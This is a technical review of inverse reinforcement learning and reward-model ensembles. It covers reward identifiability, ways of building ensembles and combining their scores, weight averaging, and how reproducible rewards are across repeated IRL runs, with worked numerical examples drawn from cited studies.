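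### What shrinks the set of fitting rewards

To learn about C, a researcher has to see the agent choose when C is available. Amin and Singh show how much a researcher can learn this way if free to build any environment. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. Then, in each other state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the worst state and the best. The agent's choice shows whether the gamble is better or worse than staying, and they adjust the odds in the next environment accordingly.

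In the A, B, C example, the agent would be indifferent between A and a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of B. That gives A, B and C rewards of (0.2, 0, 1), the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten rounds of halving would locate the 0.2 to within 0.001. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), because one environment can test all the states at once. The method recovers any reward that isn't constant, up to shift and scale.

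Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, where the researcher could only move walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. They measured the largest error in the reward of any square. After one maze, this error was above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 with the better of two random selection methods, and 0.27 when each maze was chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. These figures are a best case, because the agent was perfectly optimal and the researcher saw its whole policy.

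In Amin, Jiang and Singh's (2017) "repeated inverse reinforcement learning", "repeated" refers to observations rather than training runs. The agent faces a sequence of tasks, and a human provides a new demonstration whenever the agent acts suboptimally. Retraining on the same data with a new seed adds no new demonstrations.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for partly random agents, two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if the environments or the discount rates differ in the right way. In the exits example, watching the agent after the rebuilding would show whether its chance of going left was 73% or 0.03%. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies could have large effects if the two environments are too similar.

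*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects demonstrations. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, with 1 and 2 marking the two environments, then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, which is one less than full rank because the constant remains undetermined. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

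Rolland and colleagues also prove that in some settings no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. If part of the state, such as the wind, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, then a bonus for windy days never affects behaviour and so can't be inferred from it. Such a bonus may not matter, though. In their simulated grid with wind, the reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern.

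In general, every reward that fits the experts already observed will work in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would rule out none of those rewards. When this condition holds, a single run whose reward fits is as good as an average of a hundred. Otherwise, some of the rewards that fit lead to a suboptimal policy in the new environment, and the average may be one of them.

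Assumptions can also shrink the set of rewards that explain the same behaviour. In a model of company investment with 400 states, data from two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the necessary 799, so their behaviour did not determine the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts' behaviour determined it exactly. If those features were wrong, every run would share the error.

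In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) use Bayesian IRL to choose the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. After each round, their method finds the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve in each environment under the current posterior, then collects demonstrations where that loss is largest. They prove that if the largest loss is zero, a policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every available environment. In a maze with three goals, an expert always walks to the nearest one, so repeating the same maze reveals only that goal. Their method found all three goals after three mazes with two demonstrations each, while a fixed maze and randomly generated mazes both missed some. These results are single examples, not averages over many trials.

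For larger problems they used adversarial IRL, a neural method that returns one reward per run. They used the rewards learned separately from each environment as a rough substitute for a posterior only when choosing the next environment, and they fit the final reward jointly to all the demonstrations. Averaging the separate rewards would have been risky, because the convexity argument applies only when all members fit the same data. Suppose one environment shows A beating B and another shows C beating A. Separate runs might return rewards of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1) for A, B and C, each fitting its own environment. Their average, (1, 1.5, 0.5), gets both comparisons wrong.

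Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the final rewards by training fresh policies on them in environments that the expert had never visited. They used a maze and three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity they altered. Every method had 50 demonstrations. In the results, 0 is the performance of a random policy and 100 that of the expert:

| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by the method |
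|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

These are averages over five repetitions for the maze and ten for the robots, with standard errors between 2 and 13. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, using several environments worked better than using one, but choosing them carefully added nothing. On the maze and Swimmer, most of the gain came from choosing the environments carefully. In the maze, giving the single-environment method more demonstrations of the same layout did not significantly improve its results.

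## How are reward ensembles built and combined?

An ensemble can only average out errors that its members don't share, so how researchers build the members matters a lot. Nearly all published methods are for preference-trained reward models. The methods that use the least compute add heads to a single model, while those that use the most repeat the pretraining for every member. Sharing more of the network reduces compute, but it also leaves the members with more errors in common.

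### Several heads on one model

The usual reward head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each of the base model's output features by a weight and adds up the results. One base model can have several heads. Banerjee and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model with 2,048 output features. They first trained the whole model with one head, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. Then they froze the base model, added nine more heads and trained all ten for another 7 hours. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total. The ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, about as much as one model. Ten full models would take up about 90 GB and, at the same speed, need 510 hours of training.

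The paper's main text describes the heads as ten independently trained reward models. Each head has its own weights and loss, but all ten use the features the base model learned during the first 51 hours. If one of those features mostly reflects an answer's length, every head receives it.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear heads to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained the heads and the model together. One epoch was enough for this ensemble, whereas they trained three separate reward models for three epochs each, a total of nine passes through the data. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores, and language models trained against them performed about equally well when scored by a larger reward model.

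*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including dropout, which needs no additional heads. Dropout switches off a random selection of the final features, and scoring an answer several times with different selections gives several scores. These scores all come from one training run, so their spread may be a poor guide to what another run would have learned.

### The mean of linear heads is one linear head

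Write φ(x) for the features of answer x and w_m for the weights of head m. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} w_m \cdot \phi(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} w_m\Big)\cdot \phi(x) = \bar w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The mean of ten linear heads is also a linear head, whose weights are the average of theirs. The averaged ensemble therefore cannot represent any reward that a single head couldn't, and anyone who only wants the mean can keep the averaged head and delete the original ten.

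Averaging might still give better weights, mainly by reducing the randomness left over from initialization when training stops early. Some of that randomness can remain even after long training. Under plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights along the differences φ(preferred) − φ(rejected) in the current batch, so a head keeps its random starting value in any direction where no pair differs. Averaging ten heads divides the typical size of this leftover by √10, or about 3, but starting a single head from zero removes it completely.

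The identity also applies to some reward models learned through IRL. Joselowitz and colleagues trained a linear layer on a frozen language model, so averaging several of their runs on the same base model would produce another linear layer.

The minimum of several linear heads is not linear, and neither is their spread, so an ensemble of heads can still provide something that one head can't. For the spread, though, a formula can replace the ensemble. *RewardUQ* includes a "Bayesian linear head", which estimates the uncertainty of a score as

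$$u(x) = \sqrt{\phi(x)^\top H^{-1} \phi(x)}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \Delta\,\Delta^\top$$

where Δ is the difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose there is only one feature, λ is 1 and the squared differences add up to 99. H is then 100, and an answer with a feature value of 2 has an uncertainty of 2/√100 = 0.2. If the training pairs had never differed in that feature, H would be 1 and the uncertainty would be 2.

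Small neural networks can replace the linear heads, and then the mean is no longer equivalent to one head. These networks still depend on the base model's features. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, methods that kept the base model frozen did much better when it had already been finetuned as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs. When the base model was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than methods that trained it too. No method was consistently best on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones.

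### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each member change the inside of the network without a full copy of its weights. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns an update:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Each member has its own A and B, and all members share W₀. Because the updates affect inner layers, scoring an answer takes a separate pass through the network for each member, while an ensemble of heads needs only one.

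Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ensembles of five adapters in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. The trainable weights came to 4.53% of the parameters of OPT-350M, a small language model, and 1.25% of those of the larger Llama2-7B.

Every B starts at zero, so the adapters don't change the base model at first. Zhai and colleagues found that the spread of ordinary LoRA members was a poor measure of uncertainty, and suspected that the members were too alike. To make them differ more, they stacked the members' A matrices vertically and added a loss term that favours stacks with many independent rows. The number of independent rows is hard to optimize directly, so they used the sum of the stack's singular values divided by its overall size (its Frobenius norm). For two adapters with one row each, this measure is 1 if both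 rows are (1, 0), and 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Calculating it slows training.

With Llama2-7B, a single fully finetuned model was 68.5% accurate on held-out comparisons, while averaging five ordinary LoRA adapters gave 71.0% and averaging five diversified ones gave 72.0%. With the small OPT model, the accuracies were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. The comparison doesn't include one LoRA adapter on its own, so part of the gain with Llama2-7B may come from using LoRA rather than from averaging.

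Their members are also trained together rather than in separate runs. Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the members' average score, whereas the usual method applies it to each member's score. Two members with reward differences of 3 and −1 therefore have the same loss as two members with differences of 1 and 1. This loss does not require each member to fit the data, so the members' disagreement need not resemble the run-specific error of separately trained models.

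Training members jointly can also lose most of an ensemble's benefit. In early experiments on pretraining small language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that ten jointly trained models had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model's. Three independently trained models lowered the loss by about 0.14 or more compared with a single model.

### Whole models

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to finetune the entire model M times with different seeds. This takes M times as much storage and compute for training and scoring, but each member can develop its own features. Drawing a new sample of the preference data for each member adds no computation. Pretraining each member separately takes by far the most compute. Even then, the members usually have the same architecture, pretraining text and preference data.

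| Construction | What each new member trains | Passes to score an answer | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a frozen model | A head | 1 | All features, preference data |
| LoRA adapters | Small matrices and a head | M | Pretrained weights, preference data |
| Full finetuning | All weights | M | Pretrained starting point, preference data |
| Full finetuning, resampled data | All weights | M | Pretrained starting point, source of the data |
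| Separate pretraining | All weights, from scratch | M | Pretraining text, preference data |

*Pre-training under infinite compute* compared the loss of language-model ensembles whose members differed in initialization, data order, or both. Changing either one alone gave most of the benefit of changing both, and changing the data order helped more than changing the initialization.

Those models started from random weights, while a reward model usually starts from pretrained weights and only its head is random. Initialization may therefore matter even less for reward models, though the experiment doesn't test this. Heads trained side by side, as in the ensemble of Banerjee and colleagues, see the same batches in the same order, so they lack the variation in data order that helped more than initialization in language models. Giving each head its own order would take little extra compute, because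 the base model's features can be calculated once and stored.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* suggests training each ensemble member for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay (regularization that shrinks the weights). This rule of thumb held in all but one of the settings the paper tested, all of which used language models rather than reward models.

### Combining the scores

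Most ensembles use one of these aggregation rules, where r̄ is the mean of the members' scores, s is their standard deviation and k is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty:

- the mean, r̄
- the median, which is the middle score
- the minimum, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, r̄ − ks
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − ks²

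Suppose that five members give answer A scores of (2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0) and answer B scores of (1, 1, 1, 1, 8). With k = 1, the rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.94 | −0.40 | A |
| Mean − variance | 2.00 | −5.44 | A |

The fifth member's score of 8 puts B ahead on the mean, although the other four members score A higher. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that score is. The last three rules are pessimistic because they lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it. Pessimism helps if the 8 is a mistake that a policy could exploit, but it discards useful information if the fifth member is the only one to correctly score an unusually good answer.

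The penalized score depends on k and on whether the penalty uses the standard deviation or the variance. With k = 0.1, subtracting k times the standard deviation gives 1.99 for A and 2.12 for B, so B scores higher. Subtracting k times the variance gives 2.00 for A and 1.62 for B, so A scores higher. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a value of k that suits a variance penalty on one reward scale can be far too strong on another. The formula for the standard deviation also varies. Zhai and colleagues divide the squared deviations by M, as the table does, while *RewardUQ* divides by M − 1, which makes the result 12% larger for five members.

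The minimum behaves much like the mean minus k standard deviations, except that k can't be adjusted. Adding members makes the minimum more pessimistic, because the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be further below the centre than the lowest of three.

In RLHF, researchers can also use disagreement between ensemble members without changing the reward. Banerjee and colleagues keep the mean score as the reward and multiply the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of each answer's scores. The penalty for making an answer more likely is therefore larger when the members disagree more about it.

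### Zero points and scales

Now subtract 10 from both of the fifth member's scores, so that it gives A −8 and B −2. The Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same because the member still prefers B by 6. The aggregated scores do not:

| Rule | A | B | Preferred answer | Before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.4 | B | B |
| Median | 2.0 | 1.0 | A | A |
| Minimum | −8.0 | −2.0 | B | A |
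| Mean − standard deviation | −4.00 | −0.80 | B | A |
| Mean − variance | −16.00 | −1.04 | B | A |

The shift lowers both means by 2, so their order stays the same. The minimum reverses the order because the fifth member now gives both answers their lowest scores, so only its ranking counts. The penalized rules also reverse the order, because the shift makes the members appear to disagree strongly about A. The median keeps the order here only because the other four members agree so closely.

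To keep the members' zero points close together, *RewardUQ* trains each member with a regularized loss:

$$L_m = L_{\text{BT}} + \frac{c_1}{d}\,\lVert\theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{init}}\rVert^2 + \frac{c_2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(r_m(y^+) + r_m(y^-)\big)^2$$

L_BT is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, θ_m stands for the member's d trainable weights, and n is the number of pairs. y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and c₁ and c₂ set the strengths of the added terms.

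The last term is Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty. An ensemble member that scores two answers 7 and 5 has the same Bradley-Terry loss, 0.13, as one that scores them 1 and −1. The penalty squares the sum of the two scores, which gives 12² = 144 for the first member and 0 for the second, so training pulls the scores towards zero without constraining their difference. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

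The middle term keeps the weights close to their random starting values. Weights that the data barely constrain stay near those values, so the ensemble members continue to disagree there. The term is meant to preserve variety that longer training might otherwise remove.

Centring sets the zero point only by convention, and the result of a pessimistic rule depends on that convention. In the original example, if each member's scores are measured from its own score for A, A scores 0 with every member, B scores (−1, −1.1, −0.9, −1, 6), and the minimum favours A. If they are measured from B instead, A scores (1, 1.1, 0.9, 1, −6) and the minimum favours B. Both versions fit the preference data equally well. The answer used as the zero point always appears certain because preference data only contain information about differences between answers. With centring, the minimum is roughly the most pessimistic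 estimate of how far an answer's score exceeds that of a typical training answer.

The scale of each member's scores affects even the mean, as it does when averaging IRL runs. If the fifth member's original scores were ten times smaller, A would win. Preference data constrain the scale, but some members may still be more confident than others. The usual normalization takes each member's mean and standard deviation on a common set of answers, subtracts the mean from its scores and divides by the standard deviation. This removes constant shifts and differences in scale, but not shifts that vary from prompt to prompt. IRL needs normalization even more, because a perfectly optimal agent's behaviour does not constrain the scale of its reward at all.

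### Averaging the weights

Averaging the scores of M separately finetuned reward models takes M passes per answer. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) finetune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights instead of their scores. This produces a single model that scores each answer in one pass.

For a network, this is an approximation to averaging the scores. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights and δ_m for the change that finetuning makes in member m. If the changes are small,

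$$r(x;\, \theta_0 + \delta_m) \approx r(x;\, \theta_0) + g(x)\cdot\delta_m$$

where g(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The score is then nearly linear in the change, so the average change gives nearly the average score, just as with linear heads. Ramé and colleagues rely on the observation that models finetuned from the same pretrained weights are usually "linearly mode connected", which means that performance stays high along the straight line between their weights.

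Averaging the weights of networks that started from different weights can produce a useless model. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. If both weights are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the units' results add up to x for any input x. Swapping the units doesn't change the function, and a separately trained network could easily have them in the opposite order. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs 0, whereas averaging their outputs would give x.

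*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports the same contrast in language models. Averaging the weights of two separately pretrained models gave a mean score of 35% on three question-answering benchmarks, close to guessing. Averaging the outputs of two 300-million-parameter models gave 60%. When the models instead continued training from one pretrained model, averaging their weights worked slightly better than averaging their outputs. Weight averaging therefore suits finetune ensembles but not pretrain ensembles.

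In Ramé and colleagues' summarization experiments, a policy trained with *WARM* won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. This result doesn't show whether *WARM* is better than averaging the same models' scores. The merged model gives only one score per answer, so you can't take the minimum score or penalize disagreement between models. Any error that comes from the shared pretrained model also remains.

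Distillation is another way to reduce an ensemble to one model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained a language model with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. A reward model could similarly learn to predict an ensemble's mean scores, and the ensemble's members would not need to start from the same pretrained model.

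## Do repeated inverse reinforcement learning runs recover the same reward?

Some IRL algorithms recover the same reward every time they are trained on the same demonstrations. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) study maximum-entropy IRL with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and they argue that the method gives a unique set of weights. Their algorithm starts from weights of zero and calculates exact gradients, so the random seed has no effect and averaging repeated runs would be pointless.

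This agreement doesn't make the reward right. Snoswell and colleagues found that earlier algorithms for the method only approximate the gradients when the environment involves chance, and that exact gradients improve reward learning. Rerunning an earlier algorithm would have repeated the same approximation error.

Neural IRL methods usually start from random weights and have no such guarantee.

### Recovering a known toxicity reward

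Joselowitz and colleagues could compare their recovered rewards with a known target, the toxicity classifier they had used for RLHF. Their experts were two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each recovered reward on 750 toxic and 750 clean sentences and tested it on 250 of each. A positive score counted as a prediction that the text was clean.

| | 70M | 410M |
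|---|---|---|
| Headline accuracy | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Clean test sentences classified correctly | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Toxic test sentences classified correctly | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Test accuracy that these two rates imply | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The paper's headline accuracies are higher than its test results imply, and it doesn't explain the difference. All of these figures also measure agreement with human labels, but the aim was to recover the classifier. On the test set, the 410M reward model agreed with the classifier 72.0% of the time. Calling every sentence clean would have produced 64.2% agreement, because the classifier missed many toxic sentences. Most of the reward model's accuracy on human labels is therefore weak evidence that it recovered the classifier's reward.

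The 70M reward model missed half of the toxic sentences, while the 410M model rejected a quarter of the clean ones. Averaging their scores might cancel some of these opposite errors, but only if the scores are on a common scale. The average scores of clean and toxic text were 10.0 apart in the 70M model and 25.7 apart in the 410M model, so the larger model would dominate an average of raw scores. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps were more similar, at about 1.9 and 2.7.

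Averaging two reward models would not remove other mistakes, because both models can make them. When Joselowitz and colleagues reworded a polite passage about deleting an encyclopedia article, the classifier's score barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 70M model's score fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M model's from 18.28 to 7.75. The average of the two models' scores would also have fallen by more than half. This is only one passage, and rewording another polite passage produced smaller changes.

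### Sixty rewards from one run

The 60 reward models in Joselowitz and colleagues' study are snapshots of a single training run. Of the eight that classified toxicity well, three mainly give clean text high scores, three mainly give toxic text low scores, and two put more weight on overall precision. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could pick whichever suits the task, or ensemble them "for reduced uncertainty", but they don't test an ensemble.

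Averaging these snapshots would smooth out the fluctuations late in training. But each epoch starts from the previous epoch's weights, so the snapshots share the run's starting point and much of its history. Sixty snapshots may contain little more information about run-specific error than a few independent runs.

Some of the variety may also be harmless. Let x be the score of the expert's text minus the score of the inferior text. The paper's loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair counts double. Adding a constant to every score leaves x, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This means a model that gives clean text high scores can turn into one that gives toxic text low scores with the same loss.

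This loss doesn't fix the scale of the reward either. Suppose a reward model has x = 3 on one pair and x = −1 on another. The losses are −3 and 2, which add up to −1. Multiplying every score by 100 lowers the total to −100, although the model still ranks the second pair incorrectly. The loss has no minimum, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops, unless something else limits it. The paper's general algorithm limits the length of the weight vector, which would fix the scale, and its training details mention a minimum margin, which would not. Neither appears in the printed loss. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest bounding the range of rewards to address non-identifiability.

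### Fifteen seeds and a bad expert

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards for a new round of RLHF and measured how often the resulting language models produced toxic text. They report results across 15 seeds but don't specify whether they learned the reward again for each seed, so the spread could come from IRL, RLHF or the evaluation alone.

| Toxicity ratio | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
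| Before RLHF | 0.0559 | 0.0677 |
| RLHF with the original classifier | 0.0419 ± 0.0035 | 0.0608 ± 0.0056 |
| RLHF with a reward from a good expert | 0.0405 ± 0.0053 | 0.0611 ± 0.0051 |
| RLHF with a reward from a poor expert | 0.0883 ± 0.0211 | 0.0661 ± 0.0119 |

The poor experts were models whose RLHF had hardly reduced toxicity. Their text was much like the text it was supposed to improve on, so the demonstrations contained little information about the classifier. Training the 70M model with the resulting reward made it more toxic than it had been before any RLHF.

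If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the mean of 0.0883 has a standard error of about 0.005, which puts it about six standard errors above the starting value of 0.0559. Running 60 seeds instead of 15 would halve the standard error, but removing the harm would take better demonstrations.

The 70M model trained on the recovered reward was slightly less toxic than the one trained on the original classifier, but the difference of 0.0014 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.0016 by the same calculation.

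### Three seeds, similar choices, different rewards

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) directly compared rewards from separate IRL runs in a study of human behaviour, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They used data from earlier research on 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 people playing a highway driving game. Both games had five possible actions. They trained a separate neural reward model for each person.

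They used adversarial IRL, in which a policy imitates the person while a reward network learns to tell the two apart. The probability that an action a in state s came from the person is modelled as

$$\frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

where r is the learned reward and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action. Improving this classification raises the reward of actions that the person takes more often than the policy does. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps repeat. Small differences between runs can persist because each network keeps changing what the other one learns from.

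Kim and colleagues' version, SC-AIRL, trains several policies that look different numbers of steps ahead but share one reward. Another network, the router, sets each policy's weight in each state.

One study trained each version of its model with three seeds on the same data from the crossing game. In the main version, the model's most probable action matched the person's action 76.8%, 76.8% and 76.7% of the time. Accuracy was almost as stable in two other versions with different routers, varying by at most 0.5 percentage points across seeds. But the rewards from two of the seeds had a correlation of only 0.798.

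Accuracy can be similar across runs even when the rewards differ, partly because two runs can have the same accuracy while making mistakes in different states. Kim and colleagues also fit the router directly to people's actions after the reward is finished, so it can make up for some differences between rewards. In every run, they add the same fixed reward for finishing and penalty for collisions, which pushes the policies towards similar behaviour whatever the learned reward is. The accuracies above were measured on the training data. On new episodes, accuracy averaged 0.647 and ranged from 0.643 to 0.651.

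### What the correlation measures

To compare two runs, Kim and colleagues make two lists for each person, one per run, of the rewards for all five actions in every state the person visited. For the median person in the crossing game, each list has about 22,700 rewards. They calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists, then average the correlations over people.

Adding a constant to all of one run's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change this correlation. Potential shaping does change it but leaves optimal behaviour the same, so some of the measured disagreement could be harmless.

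The correlation can also hide harmful disagreement, because it mixes differences between states with differences between actions. For example, suppose one run gives two actions rewards of 10 and 11 in a safe state and 0 and 1 in a dangerous state, while another run swaps the two rewards within each state. The correlation is 0.98, yet the runs rank the actions in opposite orders in both states. Calculating the correlation separately for each state would reveal this.

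In the one comparison between actions that they report, Kim and colleagues sorted moments in the crossing game into ten types of situation by whether the player was on the road and how close the cars were. Averaged over players, the rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten types, with every seed. The runs agreed on this broad preference even though the detailed rewards differed.

They repeated the comparison with new training runs that set some episodes aside, and with standard adversarial IRL, which assumes that people plan over the whole future:

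| Average correlation between rewards | Crossing, training states | Crossing, new states | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of standard adversarial IRL | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One run of each | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

In the crossing game, standard adversarial IRL returned more reproducible rewards than SC-AIRL but was worse at predicting people's actions, with an accuracy of 0.549 on new episodes. Choosing between the two methods by how closely their runs agreed would therefore have selected the worse predictor.

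### How reproducible would an average be?

Kim and colleagues don't average the rewards from different seeds, but the correlation between those rewards allows a rough prediction of how reproducible their average would be. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to predict how much more reproducible a test score becomes when the test is longer, and the same reasoning applies to averaging runs.

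Let C be the variance that the runs' rewards have in common, and let s² be the variance of the run-specific error. Two single runs have a correlation of c = C/(C + s²). Averaging M runs reduces the run-specific variance to s²/M, so two separate averages of M runs have a correlation of

$$c_M = \frac{C}{C + s^2/M} = \frac{Mc}{1 + (M-1)c}$$

With c = 0.798 and M = 5, the correlation between averages is 3.99/4.19, or about 0.95. It would be 0.89 for averages of two runs and 0.98 for averages of ten.

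This is an illustration, not an experimental result. The formula assumes that run-specific errors are independent, that all runs have the same variance and that all pairs of runs have the same correlation. The last assumption looks reasonable in the crossing game, where the three pairs of seeds had correlations of 0.796, 0.798 and 0.799 in the runs with episodes set aside. But those figures are averages over people. For one person, two runs had a correlation of only 0.71, which would give about 0.93 for averages of five runs.

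The result would also show reliability only. C contains both the true reward and the shared error, and the formula doesn't separate them. Suppose that 20% of a run's variance is run-specific and that shared error makes up some part of the other 80%. If the shared error is uncorrelated with the true reward, the possible correlations include:

| Shared error, as a share of one run's variance | One run with the true reward | Five-run average with the true reward | Unlimited average with the true reward | Two five-run averages with each other |
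|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The last column is the same in every row, so averages can correlate at 0.95 whether recovery is excellent or poor. Nobody knows what reward the players were actually pursuing, so we can't tell from the study which row is closest. Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of a person's behaviour in one environment, not as the person's true reward.

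The comparison between methods suggests that runs of the same method share some error. Dividing the correlation between the methods by the geometric mean of their correlations between seeds estimates how well the methods would correlate if each were averaged over unlimited seeds. In the crossing game this is 0.751/√(0.798 × 0.847), or about 0.91. More seeds would not close the remaining gap, because it comes from differences between the methods, including their assumptions about planning and details such as a potential-shaping term that only the standard method learns. Unless the gap is a harmless difference such as potential shaping, at least one method has an error that all its runs share. In the highway game the same estimate is about 1.00, so variation between seeds can account for all the disagreement between the methods.

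When Kim and colleagues estimated how far ahead people plan, training the router for longer made the estimates more repeatable but the predictions worse. With 2,500 training steps instead of 500, the correlation between seeds rose from 0.45 to 0.61 for one measure, how much a person's planning depth varied between situations. The loss on new episodes also rose, from 1.58 to 1.87.

### A distribution over rewards

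Instead of repeating the training, one can estimate the whole range of plausible rewards at once. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with Bayesian IRL. As in the earlier toxicity study, the expert is a model after RLHF, and the inferior text comes from the same model before RLHF. The reward is again a weighted sum of frozen features, but each weight has a mean and a variance instead of a single value.

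Their audit has three stages:

- **Estimating the posterior.** They start with a Gaussian prior centred on zero for every weight. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the likelihood that the expert's text beats the inferior text. Because the exact posterior is too hard to calculate, they fit the closest Gaussian in which the weights are independent.
- **Checking the uncertainty.** They divide the data into five parts and update the posterior after each, using the last posterior as the next prior. They also test whether the reward's variance is higher on unfamiliar text.
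- **Testing the reward.** They use the posterior mean as the reward in RLHF and compare the result with RLHF on the original reward.

The recovered reward scored the expert's text higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate task, recovering a reward for helpfulness, both models reached about 73%.

The posterior became narrower with every round. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in non-identifiability, and they propose treating any widening as a sign of conflicting data. But the mathematics of their model makes narrowing almost automatic. At the best fit in each round, the variance σ² of weight j satisfies

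$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,\Delta_j^2$$

where Δ_j is the difference in feature j between the two texts, p is the predicted probability that the expert's text wins, and α is a fixed constant. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so new pairs never widen a fully fitted posterior, even if they contradict the old ones. Labels from coin flips would keep p near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, and could narrow the posterior faster than consistent labels would.

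The size of the narrowing is also easy to misread because Bou and colleagues measure it by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of all the variances and so depends on the number of features. With Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds, while accuracy on pairs was 76.0% and 75.2%, respectively. The model has 2,048 features, so the difference of 701 means that a typical weight's variance was about 29% lower after five rounds. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower log-determinant, −1,285, because it has 4,096 features, but the variance of a typical weight was higher, at about 0.73 compared with 0.65 in the smaller model after five rounds.

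The variance of the reward was more useful for detecting unusual text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well different signals detected the affected texts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, the mean reward 0.63 to 0.70, and an ordinary toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. Across texts, the variance correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data. For a linear reward, this is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the variance is itself a weighted squared distance from the average training text. High variance therefore identifies unfamiliar text, but it doesn't measure how wrong the reward is.

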